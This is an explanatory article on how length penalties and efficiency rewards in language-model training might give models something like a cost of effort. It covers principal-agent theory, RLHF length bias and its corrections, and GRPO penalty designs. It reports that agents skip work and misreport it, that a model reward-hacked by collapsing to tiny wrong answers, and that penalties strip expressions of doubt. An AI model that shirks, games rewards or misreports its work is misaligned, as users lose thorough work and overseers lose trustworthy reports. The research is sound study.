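# Length penalties and compute-efficiency rewards: do they give AI models something like a cost of effort?

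## What is a cost of effort, and could training give a language model one?

Length penalties are deductions from a language model's score during training when it produces long output. Developers use them, along with other rewards for computing efficiency, to make models cheaper and faster to run. In economics, the cost of effort is whatever a worker personally loses by working harder. It explains why workers shirk, or do less than their employer wants, when the employer cannot see how hard they are working. A length penalty looks much like a cost of effort. If it has a lasting effect on the model, AI systems that work for people might cut that work short for roughly the same reason an unsupervised employee does.

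### Tokens, reasoning and rewards

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. It writes one token at a time, and each takes another round of computation on expensive hardware. Companies that sell access to models mostly bill by the token.

Much of a model's output is working that never appears in the answer. Given a hard question, current models first write out trial calculations, false starts and checks. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and measure its length in reasoning tokens. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tells customers in its documentation to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Customers who build on OpenAI's models cannot read these tokens but pay for them as output. They can choose an effort setting, which guides how much the model reasons. The settings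 run from "none" to "max", though some models accept only part of the range.

When a model works as an agent, the commands it uses to open files, run programs and search the web are also made of tokens. Anthropic's effort setting for its Claude models applies to every token in a response. At lower settings, Claude issues fewer and shorter commands and checks its own work less. An agent that uses fewer tokens may therefore be writing more concisely, or it may be skipping steps such as opening a file.

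Developers shape how much a model writes partly through reinforcement learning. They give the model a task, such as a math problem with a known answer, and have it make many complete attempts, called rollouts. A program gives each rollout a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make whatever the high-scoring rollouts had in common more likely. If the reward falls as a rollout gets longer, short rollouts score higher than equally good long ones, and over many rounds the model's rollouts gradually become shorter.

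Commercial models are trained this way. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company's reinforcement learning "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time", because a service for billions of users has to use reasoning tokens efficiently. Meta reported that on some tests, including the mathematics competition AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to use far fewer tokens, and later its reasoning lengthened again as its results improved further. The penalty did not push the model to write as little as possible, because correct answers still earned reward and the model could gain by reasoning for longer when that improved correctness enough.

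### The simplest agency model

Economists study delegated work with principal-agent models, in which a principal wants something done and an agent (any worker, human or not) does it. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) set out the standard version in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. The agent picks an action, and each action has a cost that the agent alone bears. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so pay can depend only on the outcome. The agent picks whichever action gives the highest expected payment minus cost. The resulting conflict of interest is called moral hazard.

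Suppose a worker can do a job carefully or carelessly. Careful work succeeds with probability 0.9 and careless work with probability 0.6. Taking care costs the worker 6, in whatever units the pay comes in, and carelessness costs nothing. The employer offers a bonus *b* for success. Careful work is then worth 0.9*b* − 6 to the worker, and careless work is worth 0.6*b*. Care is the better choice only if the extra 0.3 chance of the bonus covers the cost of care:

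0.3*b* ≥ 6, so *b* ≥ 20.

| Bonus for success | Worker's gain from careful work | Worker's gain from careless work | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 | careless work |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | indifferent; careful by convention |
| 30 | 21 | 18 | careful work |

At exactly 20 the worker is indifferent. Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, because slightly more pay would make the agent prefer it as well. This is why "at least 20" is enough.

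The employer may reasonably decide not to pay for care. Suppose a successful job is worth *V* to the employer, who can pay a bonus but cannot fine the worker for failure. Care raises the expected value of the job by 0.3*V*, so employer and worker together gain from it whenever *V* is above 20. But to get careful work, the employer must pay a bonus of 20 nine times out of ten, an expected 18, while careless work requires no bonus. Paying the bonus is worthwhile only if 0.3*V* is at least 18, so *V* must be at least 60. When a job is worth between 20 and 60, the worker therefore does careless work, even though care would be worth more than it costs.

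If the cost of care is zero, the condition becomes 0.3*b* ≥ 0, and any positive bonus is enough. The worker takes the same care over a job worth 20 as over one worth 2,000. In this example, agency theory's whole explanation of shirking depends on the cost of care. The size of that cost matters too, because the bonus must be at least the cost divided by 0.3. If the cost were 0.03, a bonus of only 0.1 would be enough, and an employer might never notice the problem.

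A worker can have a cost of effort without getting tired. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, wrote the agent's utility as *u*(*s*(*x*)) − *c*(*e*), where *x* is the result, *s*(*x*) the pay for it, *u* the value of the pay to the agent, *e* the effort and *c*(*e*) its cost. He warned against taking the word "effort" literally, because the same model covers a lawyer serving a client or a chief executive serving a board. The agent need only find the service "privately costly", and perhaps only "beyond some base level". A worker may do a fair amount without pay and need an incentive only for the last, tedious part of the job. This leaves open the possibility that software could have a cost of effort too, even though it doesn't get tired.

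### Why software should have no such cost, and why it might

People usually assume that software has no cost of effort. A program does not get tired or bored by the seventieth file, and it has nothing else it would rather do. Running it uses electricity and wears out chips, but the operator pays for those. On this view, when a program does too little, either somebody gave it poor instructions or it lacked the ability, and calling it lazy is a figure of speech.

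In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) propose modelling an AI agent as if its utility rose with the quality of its work and fell with the computing resources it used. This is close to calling technology lazy, which they concede "may seem odd". They argue that providers are businesses that weigh revenue against the cost of production, and that the agents they sell may come to make the same trade-off, either because the provider designs them to or because training passes on the provider's goals. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025), on AI agents in labour markets, also equates an agent's effort with "compute and other costs".

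This argument has a gap, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen partly acknowledge when they grant that their assumption conflates the agent with its provider. The provider pays for the electricity, not the agent, and the provider's interest does not always favour brevity. As they point out, a provider that bills by the token gains from wordy output, while one that sells flat subscriptions gains from doing less. A model that absorbed its provider's interests could therefore end up favouring long output. Their supporting evidence is a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to reason and to setting the default effort to a middle level. The second change was a product decision, and a model that works less at a lower setting is following the setting.

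A length penalty closes the gap more directly, because it includes the provider's costs in the model's reward. Suppose the success rates are the same as before, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and careful rollouts run 5,000 tokens longer than careless ones (the reward and token figures are invented). Care raises the expected reward by 0.3 but adds a penalty of 5,000 times the per-token rate. Training favours careful rollouts if that rate is below 0.00006, and careless ones if it is above. The penalty has the same role in the training reward as the cost of effort has in the worker's utility, except that here the bonus is fixed at 1 and the developer sets the per-token rate.

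The algebra matches, but a worker already has a cost of effort when he takes the job, and the employer has to work around it. A model has no such cost until a developer writes one into the reward, and the developer also sets the reward for success. In the discussion under *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter remarked that people delegate to AI by setting what it is motivated to do, whereas an employer would draw up a contract. One of the essay's writers agreed that economists would put that motivation into the agent's utility function. On this reading, a length penalty is an attempt, perhaps an unwitting one, to shape the model's motivation as well as to set its incentives.

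A reward that penalises length may not give the model the cost of effort it specifies. Training makes some patterns of output more likely than others, rather than giving the model the reward formula and telling it to maximise the result. Many different dispositions would produce the same short rollouts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the general point that economic models suit AI agents to the extent that both start from optimisation, but that the way developers build AI systems can make an agent behave differently from what economic theory predicts.

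### Charge, tendency and aversion

Discussions of "lazy" models tend to conflate three things: the penalty deducted from the training reward, a learned tendency to be brief, and an aversion to effort. The last would matter most for agency theory. It is a disposition to give up other things the model pursues in order to do less work, even where no penalty applies.

The example of a clerk shows how a charge, a tendency and an aversion differ. The clerk spent years writing telegrams, and the post office's charge for each word taught him to be brief. He now writes letters, which cost the same to post whether they run to one page or three, but he still keeps them short. This is a tendency, and he will write a longer letter if a friend asks for one. If he had an aversion, he would leave out news he badly wanted the friend to have to avoid filling another page, even with plenty of paper and no charge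 per word.

The penalty for long answers applies only during training. After release, the customer pays for the tokens, and the model loses nothing by producing them. The effects of training remain in the weights. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains this for the effort setting: training taught the model how to behave at each level, the weights no longer change, and the level arrives with the customer's request as part of the input. A deployed model that stops early therefore saves itself nothing at that moment. Either it is following an instruction to be economical, or training has left it with some disposition to stop, and we can't tell which disposition just from knowing that training penalised length.

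In the bonus example, if the charge left no trace, the deployed model's cost of care would be zero, and the slightest reason to take care would be enough. A tendency changes what the model does when nobody specifies otherwise. It can do real damage if the usual length is too short for the job, but a clear instruction to be thorough should easily shift it. An aversion would give the model a positive cost of care, like the worker's 6. Instructions, or the value of finishing the task, would then have to outweigh that cost, so only strong enough reasons would make the model take care. All of these can produce the same short answer, so telling them apart takes experiments designed for that purpose.

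"Aversion" here describes how a system behaves and implies nothing about feeling. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a principal-agent model of long-lived AI assistants, takes the same approach. It combines an assistant's choices about which tools to use, how often to retry and how much of its memory to consult into one hidden, costly quantity called effort. On patience, it claims that an assistant can behave as if it discounted the future and that researchers can measure this, but it makes no claim about the assistant's experience.

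The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, takes the stronger possibility seriously. In July 2026 he told Fortune, for an article about agents that skip work and misreport it (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*), that developers train their models to get by without heavy computation for "obvious economic reasons". He called this a case of implicit goals that end up in conflict with other goals and with users' instructions. Meta's account of Muse Spark supports his description of the training. It is a much larger claim that the result is a goal, in the sense of something the model will trade other things for, and Bengio made the remark in an interview, with no experiment to support it.

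Others doubt that lasting laziness comes so easily. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers whether developers could make AI safer by making it too lazy to seize power. It argues that an AI that is both extremely capable and reliably unwilling to exert itself does not look easy to build. That argument concerns systems far more capable than a coding assistant, and laziness firm enough to rely on for safety. A much weaker aversion to effort could still lead a model to leave a long, tedious job half done.

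## Why did training on human preferences make answers longer, and how was that corrected?

Before developers penalized language models for long answers, they had been rewarding them for length by accident. Chat models trained on human preferences wrote longer answers than before, often without telling the reader more. Researchers have spent several years trying to remove this accidental reward. Removing it shortens answers, as a length penalty does, but need not penalize length.

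### How a reward model comes to pay for length

People find it hard to score an answer to an open question, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. They then train the chat model to write answers that score highly, with points deducted if it drifts too far from the model they started with.

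A formula published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. If *R*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to question *x*, the probability that a person picks answer *y*₁ over answer *y*₂ is

exp *R*(*x*, *y*₁) / (exp *R*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *R*(*x*, *y*₂)).

The predicted chance that a person will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the first answer leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

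The reward model learns to favor length from the raters' choices, since the formula doesn't mention length. Raters struggle to evaluate complex answers and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Suppose they pick the longer answer 60% of the time, and the reward model has found no other difference between good and bad answers. The best fit then scores the longer answer about 0.41 points higher. During reinforcement learning, the chat model can gain those points by writing a longer answer to any question, including the 40% where a rater would have picked the shorter one.

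Other surface features can have the same effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, since reward models can favour an answer that opens with "Sure!".

### How much of the improvement was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the whole procedure on three sets of preferences, using models with 7 billion weights. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, users' votes on a technical forum decided which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one of them under an instruction that made it worse.

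| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

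To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Any gain within a bin had to come from something other than length. On WebGPT, gains within bins made up 2% of the total, and the rest came from a shift to longer answers. The figure for Stack probably understates the effect of length, because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

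For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which was highest at a target such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Models trained on it did about as well as models trained on the learned reward. Language models judged the answers in place of human raters, and they may favour longer answers. But that bias can't fully explain the result, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text on WebGPT than the length-only training did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Training for length evidently changed the content as well. The result still undermines the win rate as evidence for the reward model, since a formula that ignored content did about as well.

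Research by Singhal and colleagues helps explain how a 56% tendency in the data produced a correlation of 0.72. They followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward model gave both answers nearly equal scores in most of them. Its confident predictions came from a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer was usually the preferred one. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

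### Removing a bonus and charging a price

The effect of a correction is easier to see with a simplified score, equal to quality plus *b* times length in hundreds of tokens. A reward model with ordinary length bias has a positive *b*. Suppose there are three answers to the same question, with invented numbers: a short one (quality 6, 200 tokens), a thorough one (quality 7, 500 tokens) and a padded one (quality 6, 800 tokens).

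| *b* | Short | Thorough | Padded | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 | padded |
| 0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | thorough |
| −0.1 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.2 | thorough |
| −0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | short |

Going from +0.5 to 0 removes the bonus for length, so padding no longer gives an answer an advantage, and a model trained on the new score will write less. But the new score doesn't penalize length. If another 300 tokens improve the answer at all, they raise the score, just as any positive bonus is enough to motivate a worker with no cost of effort.

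When *b* is negative, longer answers lose reward. At −0.1, the penalty is small enough to discourage padding while the thorough answer still wins. Once *b* falls below −0.33, the penalty for the extra 300 tokens outweighs the extra point of quality, so training rewards the worse answer because it takes less work. A cost of effort has this structure, and so do the penalties on reasoning tokens that developers now use.

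If a model's answers become shorter after a correction, training may only have stopped rewarding length, rather than started penalizing it. Even with an explicit penalty, longer answers can still earn more reward if the penalty is smaller than the bonus the reward model gives for length. Singhal and colleagues subtracted an amount proportional to length from the reward. On two of their datasets, training then failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, answers came down from 94 tokens to 72, which was still above the 59 they had started from, so the penalty there seems to have offset only part of the bonus.

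### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest correction is to change the preference data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for every size of gap in length, the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. This worked well on Stack, where answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 257, and the judges favoured them over those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed.

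Later methods mostly leave the preference data unchanged and use a separate part of the reward model to capture the effect of length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together and fitted their combined output to people's choices. The main model had 7 billion weights. The other had 560 million, learned faster, and received its input with random noise added, which obscured the wording but not the length. This suited the smaller model to learning crude patterns such as length, so the main model could rely less on them to fit people's choices. The researchers then used only the main model for reinforcement learning.

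In one test, ordinary RLHF made answers 34% longer than the starting model's, and the two-model method made them 14% longer. Human raters gave the two-model method's answers a 57% win rate against ordinary RLHF's, with ties counting as half. The bonus for length shrank but did not disappear. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24, from 0.26 to 0.24, or from 0.18 to 0.14, depending on the underlying model.

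In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model with two "heads", final layers that each turn the same internal representation into a number. One head scored quality and the other length, and their sum had to predict people's choices. An extra training term pushed the length head's correlation with the token count towards one and the quality head's towards zero. They then dropped the length head before reinforcement learning, and report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. They also tried subtracting a fixed amount per token from the reward, which helped less. One difficulty is that a fixed deduction can't track the relation between reward and length, which keeps changing as the chat model's answers change.

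Another problem with a fixed deduction per token is that the bonus for length does not keep growing at the same rate. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small network to track its reward using only the answer's length. The resulting curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A constant deduction per token that exactly cancels the bonus on a 50-token reply will therefore take more reward from a 500-token explanation than its length added.

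They corrected this by training the reward model further so that its scores still fitted people's choices but no longer followed the curve, alternating this training with updates to the curve itself. They then tested it separately on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where people preferred the shorter one. An ordinary reward model had agreed with people on 81% of the first group and 57% of the second. After the correction, agreement was 74% and 66%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%, because people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, and favoring length had therefore produced some correct predictions.

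Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Length bias affects this method too, and Zhao and colleagues mention two fixes from 2024. Ryan Park and colleagues added a length term to the training objective. Such a term can account for the part of each preference explained by the difference in length, so that the model learns from the rest. If the term's weight is too large, it penalises length itself. The second fix, SamPO, addresses a different problem. Direct preference optimisation compares sums over tokens, which depend on the number of tokens, so SamPO normalises them per token.

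Evaluation also needed correcting, because a judge that favours longer answers inflates the scores of verbose models and gives developers a reason to build them. AlpacaEval, a popular test, has a language model compare a system's answers with reference answers. Its length-controlled version uses a regression to estimate how much the difference in length influenced the verdicts, and then estimates the win rate the system would have had at equal length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out that this adjustment is global, learned across all the examples, while the effect of length can differ from one prompt to the next.

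### When people are right to want more

A good objection, which some of the researchers raise themselves, is that longer answers are sometimes better. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative. Zhao and colleagues add that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for more detail. They leave open whether the true correlation between preference and length is zero.

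The objection is stronger than it looks because several of the corrections are designed to produce zero correlation between score and length, which is not the same as *b* = 0. Suppose that, over some set of questions, the better answers are longer, and quality rises by 0.4 points for every 100 tokens. A score that measured only quality would then correlate with length. To bring the correlation down to zero, the reward model has to subtract 0.4 points per 100 tokens (*b* = −0.4), so a developer who meant only to remove a bonus for length would unknowingly add a penalty. At that rate, the short answer in the earlier example beats the thorough one by 5.2 to 5.0.

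It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, but the published results don't suggest that it did much harm in the cases tested. When Zhao and colleagues used their corrected reward model to label pairs for direct preference optimisation, the average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174, while the win rate, without adjusting for length, rose from 62% to 67%. The prompts were everyday chat, where answers probably had a lot of padding to cut, so a task that needs 2,000 words would be a harder test.

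Fein and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a narrower target than general neutrality about length. They ask only that, when two answers are equally correct, length alone should not change the reward enough for a wrong answer to outscore a correct one.

### What current reward models do

By that standard, recent reward models have a bias in the opposite direction. Fein and colleagues tested one older reward model, released in 2023 and built on a network called DeBERTa, and four recent ones at or near the top of a public ranking. They had a language model solve grade-school math problems many times each and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct solution over the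 incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

| Reward model | Picks the correct solution when it is concise | Picks the correct solution when it is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions at normal length and gave the longer text the higher score. The newer models can distinguish them, but they give a correct solution a lower score when it is lengthened. On at least a quarter of the problems, the AllenAI model deducted more for the added length than it awarded for correctness. The researchers attribute this to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. If they are right, *b* fell below zero in these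 cases without any length penalty.

This result may overstate the effect, because a small language model wrote the padded solutions on instruction and may have made them worse as well as longer. The effect is also smaller for answers that models write naturally. With 64 sampled answers to each math question, the correlation between length and reward was between −0.02 and +0.03 for the four recent models, compared with +0.30 for the older one. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, three of the four recent models still gave longer answers slightly higher scores, and one gave them slightly lower scores. Current reward models therefore retain some length bias, but it is mostly small, and whether it favors longer or shorter answers depends on the model and the kind of text.

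This makes it easy to overcorrect. Fein and colleagues tried an existing method that estimates a single relation between length and reward from a large pool of answers and subtracts it. Across the pool, the method reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare with one another. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation for the smallest Skywork model went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a slight bonus for length became a larger penalty. On math questions, the same method strengthened the preference for longer answers in four of the five reward models.

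The researchers' own method is to find the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates verbose from concise correct solutions, and subtract it. This raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56% to 76% and barely changed its accuracy on concise ones. It also removed most of the opposite bias from the older model, which fits the idea that a single feature of the network caused the bias in both.

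In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested how a length penalty affects a chat model. They trained a model with 3 billion weights against the Skywork-Llama reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, repeating each setting four times. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so the model had probably not lost the knowledge.

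One likely reason for the extra confidence is that a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" uses up tokens. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer came with an expression of doubt. A length penalty gives the model being trained a second incentive to leave the doubt out.

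Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or gone too far, so developers have to examine what the chat model writes after training on the corrected reward. In a survey of 30 published corrections, they found none that reported enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes. In their own experiment, training with the penalty set to zero left confidence and accuracy unchanged, even though the same reward model had given verbose solutions lower scores in the math test. Any penalty on verbosity hidden in the reward model therefore did no harm that these tests could detect, and the harm they did detect appeared when the explicit penalty was applied.

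## How are models charged for their reasoning tokens?

On tasks with a checkable answer, such as math problems, developers can train without a reward model. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This reward avoids the length bias that reward models pick up, but it doesn't penalize length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that a correct answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000, and attributes some models' habit of writing thousands of tokens to this. Developers who want shorter reasoning therefore add a length penalty. They have to decide whether to apply it to wrong answers too, and whether to compare length with a fixed standard or with other rollouts. Those choices affect which work the model learns to leave out.

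### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

Researchers who study reasoning length commonly use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it again for the model described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model attempts each question several times, and each rollout *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage, which measures how the rollout did compared with its group:

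*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Training therefore reinforces a pointless digression in a correct rollout as much as the step that solved the problem.

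If three of four rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Only reward differences within the group count, so a penalty of 0.1 on every rollout would have no effect. But if the penalty depends on length, the model can learn even from a group of four correct answers, because their rewards now differ, and only because of length.

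### Charging every answer, or only the correct ones

The simplest design is a flat charge, which every rollout pays:

*R* = *correct* − *λ* × *tokens*.

Here *correct* is 1 or 0, and *λ* is the penalty per token. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives the length that earns the most reward, which is the point where one more token would raise the chance of success by exactly *λ*. A worker with a cost of effort stops at the same kind of point, where the gain in expected bonus from a little more care no longer exceeds the cost of the extra effort. If accuracy rises smoothly with length until it levels off, any positive *λ* makes the model stop before accuracy peaks. But the loss can be tiny. When *λ* is 0.00001, the model gives up only tokens that would each have added less than a thousandth of a percentage point to accuracy.

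A correctness-gated charge applies only when the answer is correct:

*R* = *correct* × (1 − *λ* × *tokens*).

The gate matters most on questions the model will probably get wrong. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per token and the model has already used 1,000 tokens. It can answer now or reason for another 2,000 tokens, which add 0.20 to the total penalty.

| Chance of success if it answers now, and if it continues | Flat charge: gain from continuing | Flat charge: cost of continuing | Gated charge: expected reward now | Gated charge: expected reward if it continues |
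|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| 0.95, 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.855 | 0.679 |

On the hard question, the flat charge favors quitting, even though more reasoning would triple the chance of success. With the gate, the model does better to continue, because it is charged the extra 0.20 only if its answer is right, which is unlikely. On the easy question, it will almost certainly be charged either way, so both schemes favor stopping. A flat charge thus rewards giving up on hard problems and skipping the last check on easy ones. The gate removes only the first incentive. It also gives the model no incentive to abandon a hopeless problem, since 30,000 tokens used on a wrong answer incur no charge.

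Under GRPO, penalizing the length of wrong answers also matters when every rollout in a group is wrong. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, every rollout gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If it applies to wrong answers too, the shortest one gets the highest reward, so training makes quick failure more likely. Early in training, when the model gets most questions wrong, failing quickly could be much of what it learns.

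Something like this seems to have happened when Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, tested the charge that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had designed for its model Kimi k1.5. For a rollout of length *L*, that charge uses the number

0.5 − (*L* − *L*min) / (*L*max − *L*min),

where *L*min and *L*max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The number runs from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest. A correct answer gets it as a bonus or penalty, scaled by a chosen weight. A wrong answer gets it only when it is negative, so long wrong answers lose reward and short ones don't.

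Moonshot added this length penalty only in a later phase of training because it found that starting earlier made learning less stable. Yuan and colleagues applied it from the beginning, with weights from 0.01 to 1, and the answers quickly became much shorter. On logic puzzles, the penalized model's answers averaged 33 tokens at the end of training, compared with 2,632 without the penalty, and it solved few of the puzzles. On one set of math problems, the average fell to 9 tokens.

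The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model found a way to collect reward without doing the task. But wrong answers never outscored correct ones, since even at a weight of 1, the longest correct answer earned 0.5 and no wrong answer earned more than 0. The collapse more likely happened because shorter wrong answers scored higher than longer wrong ones. Two gated charges in the same test, including Arora and Zanette's, shortened answers to about 800 tokens without a collapse. That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* calls it an open question why gated charges resist collapse.

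### Charging by comparison with other correct answers

A fixed price per token takes the most reward from hard questions, where even a good solution is long. To avoid this, Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same question:

*R* = *correct* × (1 − *α* × sigmoid(*z*)), with *z* = (*L* − *mean*) / *SD*.

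The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct answers. The sigmoid function maps *z* to a value between 0 and 1, giving 0.5 for an answer of average length and more for longer ones. The constant *α* is the largest share of the reward that length can take away. As long as it is below 1, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

In a group with three correct rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and one wrong rollout, the correct lengths have a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 816. The longest correct answer therefore has *z* = 1.22 and a sigmoid of 0.77. With *α* = 0.4, its reward is 1 − 0.4 × 0.77, or about 0.69. Arora and Zanette compute its advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

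| Rollout | Reward | Advantage with the wrong rollout in the group | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.91 | +0.41 | +0.16 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.80 | +0.27 | 0.00 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.69 | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.80 | |

With the wrong rollout in the group, even the longest correct answer earns more than the average reward of the other rollouts, so training makes it more likely, though it raises the probability of the shorter correct answers more. Training would make the longest answer less likely if the wrong rollout were removed. At *α* = 0.4, a correct answer always keeps more than 0.6 of the reward, so its advantage can be negative only if more than 60% of the other rollouts are correct. The length penalty can therefore make a correct answer less likely only on questions the model already tends to get right.

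Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, see the effect of wrong answers differently. For a gated charge with a fixed price per token, they write the advantage of a correct answer, before dividing by the standard deviation, as

(1 − *s*) − *λ*(*L* − *s* × *L̄*),

where *s* is the share of correct rollouts and *L̄* is their average length. Wrong answers lower *s*, so the formula compares *L* with something shorter than the true average. The researchers conclude that training penalizes correct answers too heavily in mixed groups. The length term does get larger, but the first term, 1 − *s*, also grows, and it grows by more as long as the average correct answer earns a positive reward. On balance a wrong answer in the group helps the correct ones, as it did in the table. The researchers' other complaint is more convincing. A price that is fair on hard questions does little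 to discourage padding on easy ones, and they propose scaling it by the success rate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests another such adaptive penalty, called ALP.

Arora and Zanette had a good reason not to divide by the standard deviation: doing so cancels out *α* when every rollout is correct. Suppose the rewards of these correct rollouts are spread evenly between 1 − *α* and 1. The shortest answer beats the mean by *α*/2, and the standard deviation is *α*/√12, so the division gives √3, or about 1.73, whatever *α* is. In the example without the wrong rollout, the shortest and longest answers would get +1.22 and −1.22 at both *α* = 0.4 and *α* = 0.004. When they tried the division, answers shortened so fast that accuracy dropped sharply.

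In the bonus example, an employer could ignore a worker's cost of effort if it was small enough. A developer who uses standard GRPO can't ignore a small length penalty in the same way, because on problems the model always solves, a tiny penalty pushes it toward shorter answers as strongly as a large one. This may partly explain why, in tests by Peng and colleagues, GRPO with a linear length penalty shortened a small model's answers by 75% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but by only 16% on problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

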